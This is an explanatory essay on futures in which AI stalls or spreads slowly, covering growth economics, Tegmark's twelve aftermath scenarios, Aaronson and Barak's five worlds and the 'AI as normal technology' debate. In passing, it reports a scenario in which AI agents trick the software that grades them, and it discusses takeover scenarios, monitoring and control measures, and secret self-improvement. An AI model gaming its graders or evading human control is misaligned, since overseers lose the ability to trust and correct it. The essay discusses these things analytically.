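# Futures in which AI stalls or spreads slowly, without a decisive transition

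## What is an AI plateau, and what would count as a decisive transition?

An AI plateau is a long period in which people use AI widely, but it never causes a sudden, lasting shift in economic growth, the balance of power or who runs society. A future that stays this way for many decades is a plateau world. A decisive transition is a change within years, or at most a few decades, after which AI does nearly all important work, the economy grows many times faster than before, or people are no longer in control.

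AI can plateau even when it is very capable. In December 2026 it already is, and it is still improving, so the question about plateaus is what happens from here. According to METR, an independent group that tests AI models, the leading models in March 2024 could finish software engineering tasks of roughly 4 minutes about half the time; by February 2026 the figure was 12 hours. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British planning document, cites these measurements but warns that partial success on one kind of task does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, now builds its systems about twice as quickly as it did a year ago,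 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, but researchers disagree on a more precise definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% against that standard using the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization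 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes such definitions. It argues that human cognition is not general, and that it would be better to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Because AGI could arrive under one definition and remain years away under another, an announcement that it has arrived would not settle whether a transition is under way.

Superintelligence is a higher threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

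The term "transformative AI" is more useful here because it is defined by effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) needed a term for the developments it most wanted to prepare for. Readers tended to think it meant something smaller, which Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed on popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The first industrial revolution changed those measures far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

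Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could satisfy in any of these ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the human price, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It could take the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-centred technology that itself drives such a transition.

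None of these requires AGI. A system that could only speed up science might qualify. Karnofsky granted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, and a plateau world can satisfy only one of them. The detailed definition's clause about jobs, for example, concerns what AI *could* do. If a society had AI that met this clause but took sixty years to put that AI to work, it would have transformative AI under the detailed definition without a sudden transition.

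### Capability, growth and control

A decisive transition can show up in capability, growth or control. Capability counts only when it is used, because a model that could run a hospital but runs none has not changed who does the important jobs. For growth, the usual threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), which defines explosive growth as gross world product rising by more than 30% a year. Control, the hardest of the three to measure, is about whether people still make the decisions that matter and could still reverse them.

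The same AI capability can lead to very different outcomes. Two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios start with AI that matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay "in the loop" for most work and the economy booms. In the other, AI takes people out of the loop and displaces workers on a large scale. AI could also become dangerous without raising growth much. Slow-growing parts of an economy hold back the benefits of AI, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the same interdependence may make the risks arrive sooner. If production is a chain, strengthening one link adds little, but breaking one is very costly. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might barely raise national income but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab.

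Any one of the three is enough for a decisive transition, so a plateau world must avoid all of them. This is a stricter condition than slow growth. For example, if a country's economy grew at its old pace but a handful of people used AI to take permanent control of the country, that would not be a plateau.

Speed also matters. Karnofsky's rough definition sets no time limit, so a change as deep as the industrial revolution but spread over 150 years would satisfy it. A world that changed this gradually could still count as a plateau world, because there would be no sudden break.

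### Four routes to a plateau

A world could reach a plateau by several routes, and they differ in which quantity stops moving.

| Route | What stays roughly flat | What may still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Capability stall | Frontier capability: what the best systems can do | Adoption, new applications, output at an ordinary pace |
| Slow diffusion | Deep adoption, which creeps up only over decades | Frontier capability |
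| Economic weak links | The growth rate of output | Frontier capability, adoption, the share of tasks that machines do |
| Lasting jaggedness | Breadth: the range of tasks AI does reliably | Performance where AI is already strong |

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a capability stall in its "Progress Stalls" scenario. The best systems stop improving, while firms keep spreading the existing ones and building applications on them. The paper treats this as one of four plausible paths to 2030 and gives none of them a probability. In the most dramatic path, AI ends up equalling or surpassing people on most or all dimensions. The paper's evidence stops in October 2025, so a stall that began in December 2026 would leave people with better systems than the ones in the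 scenario, which need a great deal of prompting and checking.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a future in which AI spreads slowly. They expect its transformative effects to take decades, because inventing methods, building products from them and getting organisations to adopt those products happen at different speeds. In their scenario, people and organisations stay in control throughout. They do not claim that AI progress will stop, and they say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, so a plateau of this sort might still be followed by a decisive transition.

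A weak link is a task that output depends on and that an abundance of other inputs cannot replace. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated an American economy in which automation continues along its historical pattern. Machines take over more tasks, but growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 because the tasks left to people, who improve slowly, hold back the rest. This result depends heavily on the historical pattern. When they assumed instead that the whole economy would behave like the computer industry, growth exploded around 2060.

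Jagged capability means that AI is superhuman at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. *A Definition of AGI* described the systems of 2025 this way, as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some specific things. Jaggedness is a property of AI, and it creates a weak link in the economy only if output needs the tasks that AI cannot do. Even an AI with no gaps would still run into scarce land and natural resources, a limit that the economics blog Conversable Economist stresses in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

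The routes can also combine. For example, a hospital has good reason to be slow to adopt an AI system that performs brilliantly one day and makes mistakes the next. But evidence against one route may not count against another. Rapid progress at the frontier is evidence against a capability stall, but it isn't much evidence about weak links.

Plateau worlds also differ from two other futures without a transition. In a deliberate halt, governments or companies stop AI development that could have continued, and the halt lasts as long as they can enforce it. In a collapse, war or some other disaster destroys the industry and institutions that AI depends on. On a plateau, nobody has forbidden progress and society still functions. "AI-Fizzle", a label from Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, is closer to a plateau, but LessWrong's definition covers only futures in which AI matters less than the industrial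 or the computer revolution did. AI could matter more than that in a plateau world.

### The growth baseline

We need a baseline to judge whether growth has broken with the past. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. Growth was faster in some decades and slower in others, but on a scale where each step up is a doubling, the whole record lies very close to a straight line.

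Surprisingly, electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in those 150 years, and none of them permanently changed the line's slope. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) suggests that keeping growth at 2% may require a new general-purpose technology every few decades, and that AI may be the next one. That explanation is consistent with a plateau. However, the record covers only one country over a century and a half. Davidson points out that the growth of world output has sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years, which makes acceleration look less strange.

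Small differences in an economy's growth rate compound into large differences in its size. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

Dividing 70 by the percentage is a shortcut that works for low rates. It gives 35 and 20 for the first two rows, but at 30% it gives 2.3, which is too short.

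At 2% annual growth, people retire into an economy a little more than twice as rich as the one they started work in. A lasting rise to 3.5% would be large by American historical standards, but it would not be a decisive transition, because growth would be less than twice its old rate. At 30%, the economy would be about four times as large by the time a newborn started school. The comparison is loose, because the 30% threshold refers to total world output and the 2% to income per person in a single country, but no plausible adjustment for population would close the gap.

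### Where growth comes from

Economists split output growth into the part they can trace to more labour and capital and a remainder, which they call growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and wages make up two thirds of income. Labour then accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1 point, which leaves 1.3 points of TFP growth. In Jones's stylised accounts for the United States since the 1950s, TFP growth contributes 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth in income per person.

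Better ideas are the main long-run source of TFP, and the idea production function is a formula for how fast they accumulate:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = d × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, so the whole left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of technology.
- L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers.
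- d, on the right, is a constant that sets the scale. It has nothing to do with the d in dA/dt.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps at any one time. With λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth. Below 1 they get in each other's way or duplicate work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, uses this form with different letters. If λ is 1, American data fit a β of about 3. Each doubling of A then cuts the growth that a given research effort produces to an eighth (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), so keeping growth steady takes eight times the effort. For computer chips, Jones puts β at about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density takes roughly 15% more research than the one before. Chip density doubled some twenty times, and twenty increases of 15% multiply to a roughly sixteenfold rise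 in research effort, close to the eighteenfold rise he reports.

The formula also implies that technology grows at a steady rate only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so technology grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%. If effort stops growing, technology keeps advancing, but more and more slowly.

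Both parameters are uncertain. Economists infer TFP from a model rather than observing it directly, so the estimate depends on what the model includes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) add in *Estimating Idea Production* that it is often unclear whose work should count as research effort, and that in many cases no available measure of it fits the data better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The sign of β is more certain than its size, because American research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s while TFP growth has held steady or fallen.

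AI enters the formula through L. Historically L has meant people, and the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population in the long run. That limit would no longer apply if machines could replace people in research, and growth could speed up. If machines can only assist, L still depends on the number of people looking for ideas.

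## Why do lists of futures after superintelligence leave the plateau out?

An aftermath typology is a list of the kinds of world that could follow the creation of superintelligence. The best-known one is in the chapter "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years" of *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the cosmologist Tegmark (2017). The chapter describes twelve scenarios, ranging from utopia to extinction, and AI doesn't simply level off in any of them.

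### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each scenario in a line or two for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The scenarios fall into groups according to what happens to superintelligence.

| Superintelligence | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Exists, and people live with it or under it | Libertarian Utopia (property rights keep the peace), Benevolent Dictator (an AI openly runs society), Protector God (an AI helps in secret), Zookeeper (an AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals) |
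| Exists, but people confine it | Enslaved God |
| Exists, and prevents anyone from building another | Gatekeeper |
| Exists, and has replaced humanity | Conquerors (by force), Descendants (with a graceful exit) |
| Never exists | Egalitarian Utopia, 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction |

A plateau would belong in the last row. In "1984", a human-run surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Reversion", society gives up modern technology and lives like the Amish. In "Self-destruction", humanity dies out first, perhaps through nuclear war or engineered disease.

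Egalitarian Utopia is easy to overlook. Conn's summary describes humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds running as software) living together with guaranteed incomes and no private property, but doesn't mention superintelligence. Innovation Vista's summary of the chapter attributes the absence of superintelligence to a lack of incentives to build one. SuperSummary's study guide, *Chapter 5 Summary & Analysis*, adds that the arrangement is unstable.

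None of the four is a plateau world. "1984" is a deliberate halt, "Self-destruction" is an extreme form of collapse, and people in "Reversion" don't use AI at all. "Egalitarian Utopia" comes closest, because nobody forbids progress and society still functions, but its technology is advanced enough to run human minds as software, so it has hardly stalled.

Gatekeeper might look like a plateau to the people living in it, because robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere and technology has stopped advancing for good. But a superintelligence enforces the standstill, so people have already lost control over one of the most important decisions they could make.

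Lists of futures after superintelligence usually rest on two premises. The first is that growth continues until the economy reaches post-scarcity, when it could give everyone a very comfortable life without most people working, unless a few owners kept nearly everything. The second is that machines make human labour unnecessary because they are more capable than people and cheaper to produce. These premises describe the core of Tegmark's list but not all of it, since Reversion and Self-destruction satisfy neither.

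A plateau world could eventually satisfy the first premise. At 2% growth a year, income per person rises about sevenfold in a century. The second premise is much harder to reconcile with a plateau, because once the economy no longer needs people, AI is doing nearly all the important work. That change would be a decisive transition unless it took many decades.

### Lists that include a plateau

*Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, starts at an earlier point than Tegmark does. It sorts futures using a tree of yes-or-no questions, and the first is whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilisation recognisably continues. If so, the result is "Futurama" or, if things go badly, "AI-Dystopia". If not, superhuman AI brings either a utopia, "Singularia", or human extinction, "Paperclipalypse".

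In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls fairly soon. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, whose potential was still mostly unrealised decades after the initial excitement. They suggest that the cost of data and computation might rise so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain cheaper for most jobs. AI would still replace some workers and raise productivity, but it would not define the 21st century.

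AI changes the world much more in Futurama. It does many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, with effects comparable to those of the scientific, industrial or information revolutions. But people still use AI as a tool, and they get used to it, much as they got used to computers that beat them at chess.

A plateau world could fall under either Futurama or AI-Dystopia. The industrial revolution permanently raised growth, so a Futurama that did the same within twenty years would be a decisive transition, but one that took a century might not be. Some versions of AI-Dystopia could also be plateaus, as long as the tiny elite that gets rich doesn't take lasting control. Aaronson and Barak don't claim that their five worlds cover every possibility. They chose extreme cases, gave no probabilities (forecasters have since estimated them for all five) and noted that humanity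 could move from one world to another.

A much earlier list came from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. By this he meant the creation of beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, after which events become unimaginable to us. Vinge (2007) considered the alternative in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk in a series on long-term thinking. The Long Now Foundation (2007) explained in its summary that a singularity makes such thinking impractical, so he needed futures without one.

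In Vinge's stall, nobody learns to write programs that make full use of better hardware, and large software projects fail so badly that companies abandon them. Demand for faster chips then falls, so manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier is in sight. Vinge called the early years of this world the "Age of Failed Dreams" and sketched three futures that might follow over tens of thousands of years: a return to nuclear confrontation, a golden age with high living standards everywhere, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age, but still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

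Several recent scenario sets also include a scenario in which AI stalls or slows down. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues define a stall as a plateau that starts soon after 2025, when existing methods reach fundamental limits and nobody finds an innovation as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models). They compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. They also have a "Progress Slows" scenario, in which AI keeps improving but each doubling in the length of the tasks it can finish takes 30% longer. Their comparison here is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had found the easy ones.

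To quantify the stall, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the length of task AI could complete with 50% success would double once more and then stop growing. For software engineering, this gave a ceiling of four hours in 2030. The leading models had already reached 12 hours in February 2026, when the paper appeared. By May, METR's tests could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The four-hour ceiling is therefore obsolete, but AI could still stall at a higher level.

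The Government Office for Science's scenarios include a slowdown but no true stall, since even the lowest score on its capability scale means AI substantially better than that of 2026. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028 because of limited computing power and data and the weaknesses of current designs. AI writes nearly all code by 2030, which makes Vinge's software route look out of date, but it adds very little to economic growth. In the years to 2040, AI's economic effect could stay modest if the obstacles to adoption persist, but a sudden breakthrough could also catch institutions unprepared.

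*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called "Plateau". Developers run short of high-quality data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. The scenario has two endings. In one, a last enormous training run brings only modest gains, and by 2029 most people see AI as just another tool. In the other, the training run succeeds and the plateau ends. The think tank adds that there is no business-as-usual scenario, because even existing AI would change work and culture if enough people used it.

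These three sets end their main scenarios in 2029 or 2030, so they treat a plateau as a condition that lasts a few years. Tegmark's chapter looks 10,000 years ahead but includes no plateau. Vinge's talk combined a long horizon with a plateau, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of humanity's long-run futures, but such lists are rare.

### Reasons for the omission

The simplest explanation is that lists of futures after superintelligence assume it arrives and describe what happens next. SuperSummary describes all of Tegmark's scenarios as taking place after AI has surpassed human intelligence, so a plateau would be off topic. The explanation also fits the lists from Aaronson and Barak, the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations, which all set out to describe how AI might develop and all included a stall.

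But this can't fully explain why Tegmark leaves the plateau out, because four of his twelve scenarios never reach superintelligence. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), which polled his readers, describes the scenarios as what might happen whether or not anyone develops superintelligence. One of them is a return to an Amish-style way of life, so the list could also have included a plateau.

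Impett, a critic of the book, suggests a better reason. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett complained that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and recognises no limits except the laws of physics. That would explain what the four exceptions have in common. If engineering problems never stop progress, superintelligence can fail to appear only because people prevent it, don't want it or die first. Impett is a hostile reviewer, though, and Tegmark does discuss the path to superintelligence in earlier chapters, with sections on human-level intelligence and slow takeoff. But a slow takeoff still leads to superintelligence, which a plateau may never reach.

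Many writers also expect superintelligence to arrive abruptly, largely because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control.

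Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, so it doesn't show whether anyone will build one. It also doesn't show that the improvements stay large. Suppose each generation of machines brings an improvement r times as large as the last one. If r is 1.5, the steps get bigger and capability grows without limit. If r is 0.5, the steps shrink (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and their total never exceeds twice the first. Good's reasoning is compatible with either value, and r will be lower if ideas quickly become harder to find. But anyone who assumes an explosion will expect the intermediate stages to pass too quickly to deserve their own place on a list.

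Vinge quoted Good's argument in his essay on the singularity, but he also considered a future without superhuman minds. In that future, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to what the previous section called slow diffusion.

Vivid endings also make better reading. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns of a "half pipe of doom", a phrase he takes from the biologist Drew Endy, in which utopias and dystopias draw attention away from the large space between them. He points out that novelists and scriptwriters have to entertain to earn a living, and that what entertains people may be a poor guide to the future. For example, a novelist who wrote five AI scenarios for Smithsonian Magazine set them all in 2065, ten years after the singularity. I find this explanation more convincing for magazines than for Tegmark.

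 Vinge's account of old programmers in care homes in 2040, still asking where the singularity is, shows that a plateau can be vivid too.

High stakes have a similar effect. Aaronson and Barak dismiss AI-Fizzle in one sentence when they discuss regulation, because regulation matters little if AI has little impact. Preventing extinction matters far more, but they argue that ordinary regulation could delay a Paperclipalypse by only a few years, and that this may be a reason to concentrate on the other worlds. So high stakes alone don't justify leaving out the milder futures, where policy may be able to do more.

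Finally, a plateau can look like a mere delay before the real outcome. In a review of *Life 3.0*, Bloodworth (2018) wrote that the question about superintelligent AI is when people will create it, not whether they will. Some of the experts whom the OECD consulted expected fairly slow progress up to 2030, but thought that AI would match or surpass people in later decades. Treating a plateau as a delay is reasonable over Tegmark's 10,000 years, since a century would be only 1% of that period, but for people alive today it would be the rest of their lives.

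### When a conditional list misleads

A conditional list can be useful without being a forecast. Someone who wants to know how to confine a superintelligence, or what rights to give it, can study what might follow its creation without first working out whether it will arrive. A forecast must also include the chance that it arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of leading to the Conquerors scenario. The chance of reaching that scenario by this route is then 15% (0.60 × 0.25). Leaving out the chance of arrival would overstate it as 25%.

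A list of futures becomes misleading when people read the share of scenarios of a certain kind as a probability. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist, and comments that the clustering "reveals something", because most of the scenarios involve surrendering control. But the clustering mainly reflects how the map divides up the possibilities. Eight of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, or two thirds, contain a superintelligence. If he had added the four routes to a plateau as separate entries, the share would have dropped to half without any change in how likely superintelligence is.

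Tegmark's survey could cause a similar misunderstanding. The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents, and the breakdown by scenario shows which futures they would prefer, not which they expect. They also couldn't choose a plateau, because it wasn't among the twelve scenarios.

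## What does the "AI as normal technology" view claim?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society slowly, without a sudden break. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They reject treating AI as a separate species that decides its own future. They use "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it, and a reader could accept the prediction without accepting the advice.

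### From the laboratory to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and deepens, often only after organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a breakthrough in one doesn't automatically speed up the others. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give a slightly different version, using software as the example.

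| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Last-mile problems, unreliable output |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

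Safety matters most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used a transformer. Complex models are harder to check in advance. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) later quoted the passage about the 50 or so uses in order to dispute it.

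Slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, where losing does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but each round had to be safe enough for real roads, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays when AI has to go beyond what people already know. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and the two think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

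Adaptation is the slowest stage. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan estimated that it takes decades and said it had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. He divides an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can be held accountable for. AI speeds up writing the code, which he puts at only about a third of the work. If that part became ten times faster and nothing else changed, the whole job would still take 70% as long as before (2/3 + 1/30). Even if writing the code took no time, the engineer would be only 1.5 times as productive.

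This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on benchmark scores. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in his slides that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure what people use it to judge. A high score can also hide unreliable work, which a later section covers.

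### Superintelligence and the work of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that intelligence isn't defined clearly enough to rank different species on a single scale, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. People have gained power mainly through knowledge and tools. Narayanan remarks that a visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than the visitor's. They see AI as one more tool, so better AI makes people more capable too.

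They also think that human performance is already close to the limit in many fields. Chess is an exception because computers gain a decisive advantage from sheer calculation. In their view, most tasks are more like predicting the weather a year ahead, where chance limits accuracy no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. They make two testable predictions: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, and it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

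Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if people keep control of AI, a growing share of their work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They compare this to the industrial revolution, after which machines did most of the physical work and people operated the machines. A crane operator, for example, decides where to put loads far too heavy for a person to lift.

People can keep control in this sense without approving every action. Auditors can test a system before a company deploys it, monitoring software can flag unusual behaviour while it runs, and engineers can give it only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures require no scientific breakthrough and can keep AI safe even if its goals are not fully aligned with human values. They therefore advise governments to favour resilience, the capacity to absorb and respond to shocks,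 over attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, their view implies that safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature, because lawmakers would be solving the wrong problems.

The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate analysis. That is a large gap, because a small group could end a plateau by using military AI to take lasting control.

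### What the essay leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, roughly the middle of the range of possibilities, in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. They attach no probabilities to it. They refuse to look any further ahead, arguing by analogy that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

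Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe a change that takes decades, not a permanent plateau. The AI Futures Project used the same analogy to estimate how many decades. Industrialisation and electrification were some 50 to 100 years apart, so it guessed that Narayanan and Kapoor might have a similar interval in mind. In a later joint article with their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

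"AI as Normal Technology" also says that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. That would be compatible with a plateau world if it took a century.

### How the view developed

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that their argument never depended on capabilities stalling. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep rising rapidly, so a new model's performance isn't evidence for or against their view.

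This is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test. The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that there is a long causal chain between a more capable AI and its effects on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers will find this almost tautological. They also insist that their view isn't one end of a spectrum with a sensible middle, and they expect to be completely wrong if they are wrong at all.

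The guide argues that recursive self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the AI system. But a footnote acknowledges that the whole "AI as normal technology" thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

They stated a clearer condition in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their co-authors included three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Both sides had tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.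 They agreed that:

- AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI is close. People who lose one task to AI will probably be able to move to another, and industries will hand over work gradually.
- If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all.
- AI may beat experts on nearly all of the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
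- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- A secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The second point makes the view testable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI were in widespread use by about 2035, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory and would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. The AI 2027 team thought this outcome more likely than not within the decade, and has since moved its forecasts earlier.

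By July 2026 the condition had moved from a footnote to the opening of Narayanan's keynote, which he gave at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The framework is correct, he told the audience, "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He then tried to show that self-improvement matters less than people assume, by separating four things that they often run together:

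- **Recursive self-improvement** could mean very little or a great deal. An AI system might merely try thousands of small adjustments and keep the ones that help, which software has done for years. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world whose ideas go into AI.
- **Humanlike AI** would need abilities that nobody knows how to test. Developers can easily measure whether a new model is faster, so AI could learn to make faster models. They can't easily measure whether it is more creative.
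- **Economically transformative AI** already exists in one sense. Today's models could change the economy a great deal, but removing the obstacles to their use will take a couple of decades, with or without better models.
- **Superintelligence** would still face limits from outside. A machine that designed a cancer drug would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan's argument about creativity quickly became dated. He thought AI was nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. AI has since settled far more famous mathematical problems. His distinction between mathematics and other fields still partly holds, because a computer can check a proof, but finding one can take the kind of insight he thought AI lacked.

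Narayanan argues in the keynote that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, yet he lists self-improvement as something that could make his framework obsolete. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if self-improvement is unlikely to cause a sudden break but could do so in a way he hasn't foreseen. In that case, the framework explains why AI's effects would be slow without a sudden break, but gives much weaker grounds for believing that there won't be one.

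In October 2026 he made the argument to a general audience on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), whose title echoes a distinction in the essay. The programme's description gives a cautious version of his case, that AI is at least close enough to past revolutionary technologies for us to have a road map.

### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions.

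Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures combine very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two sides are measuring different things, and neither measures how often doctors change a treatment because of what a chatbot wrote.

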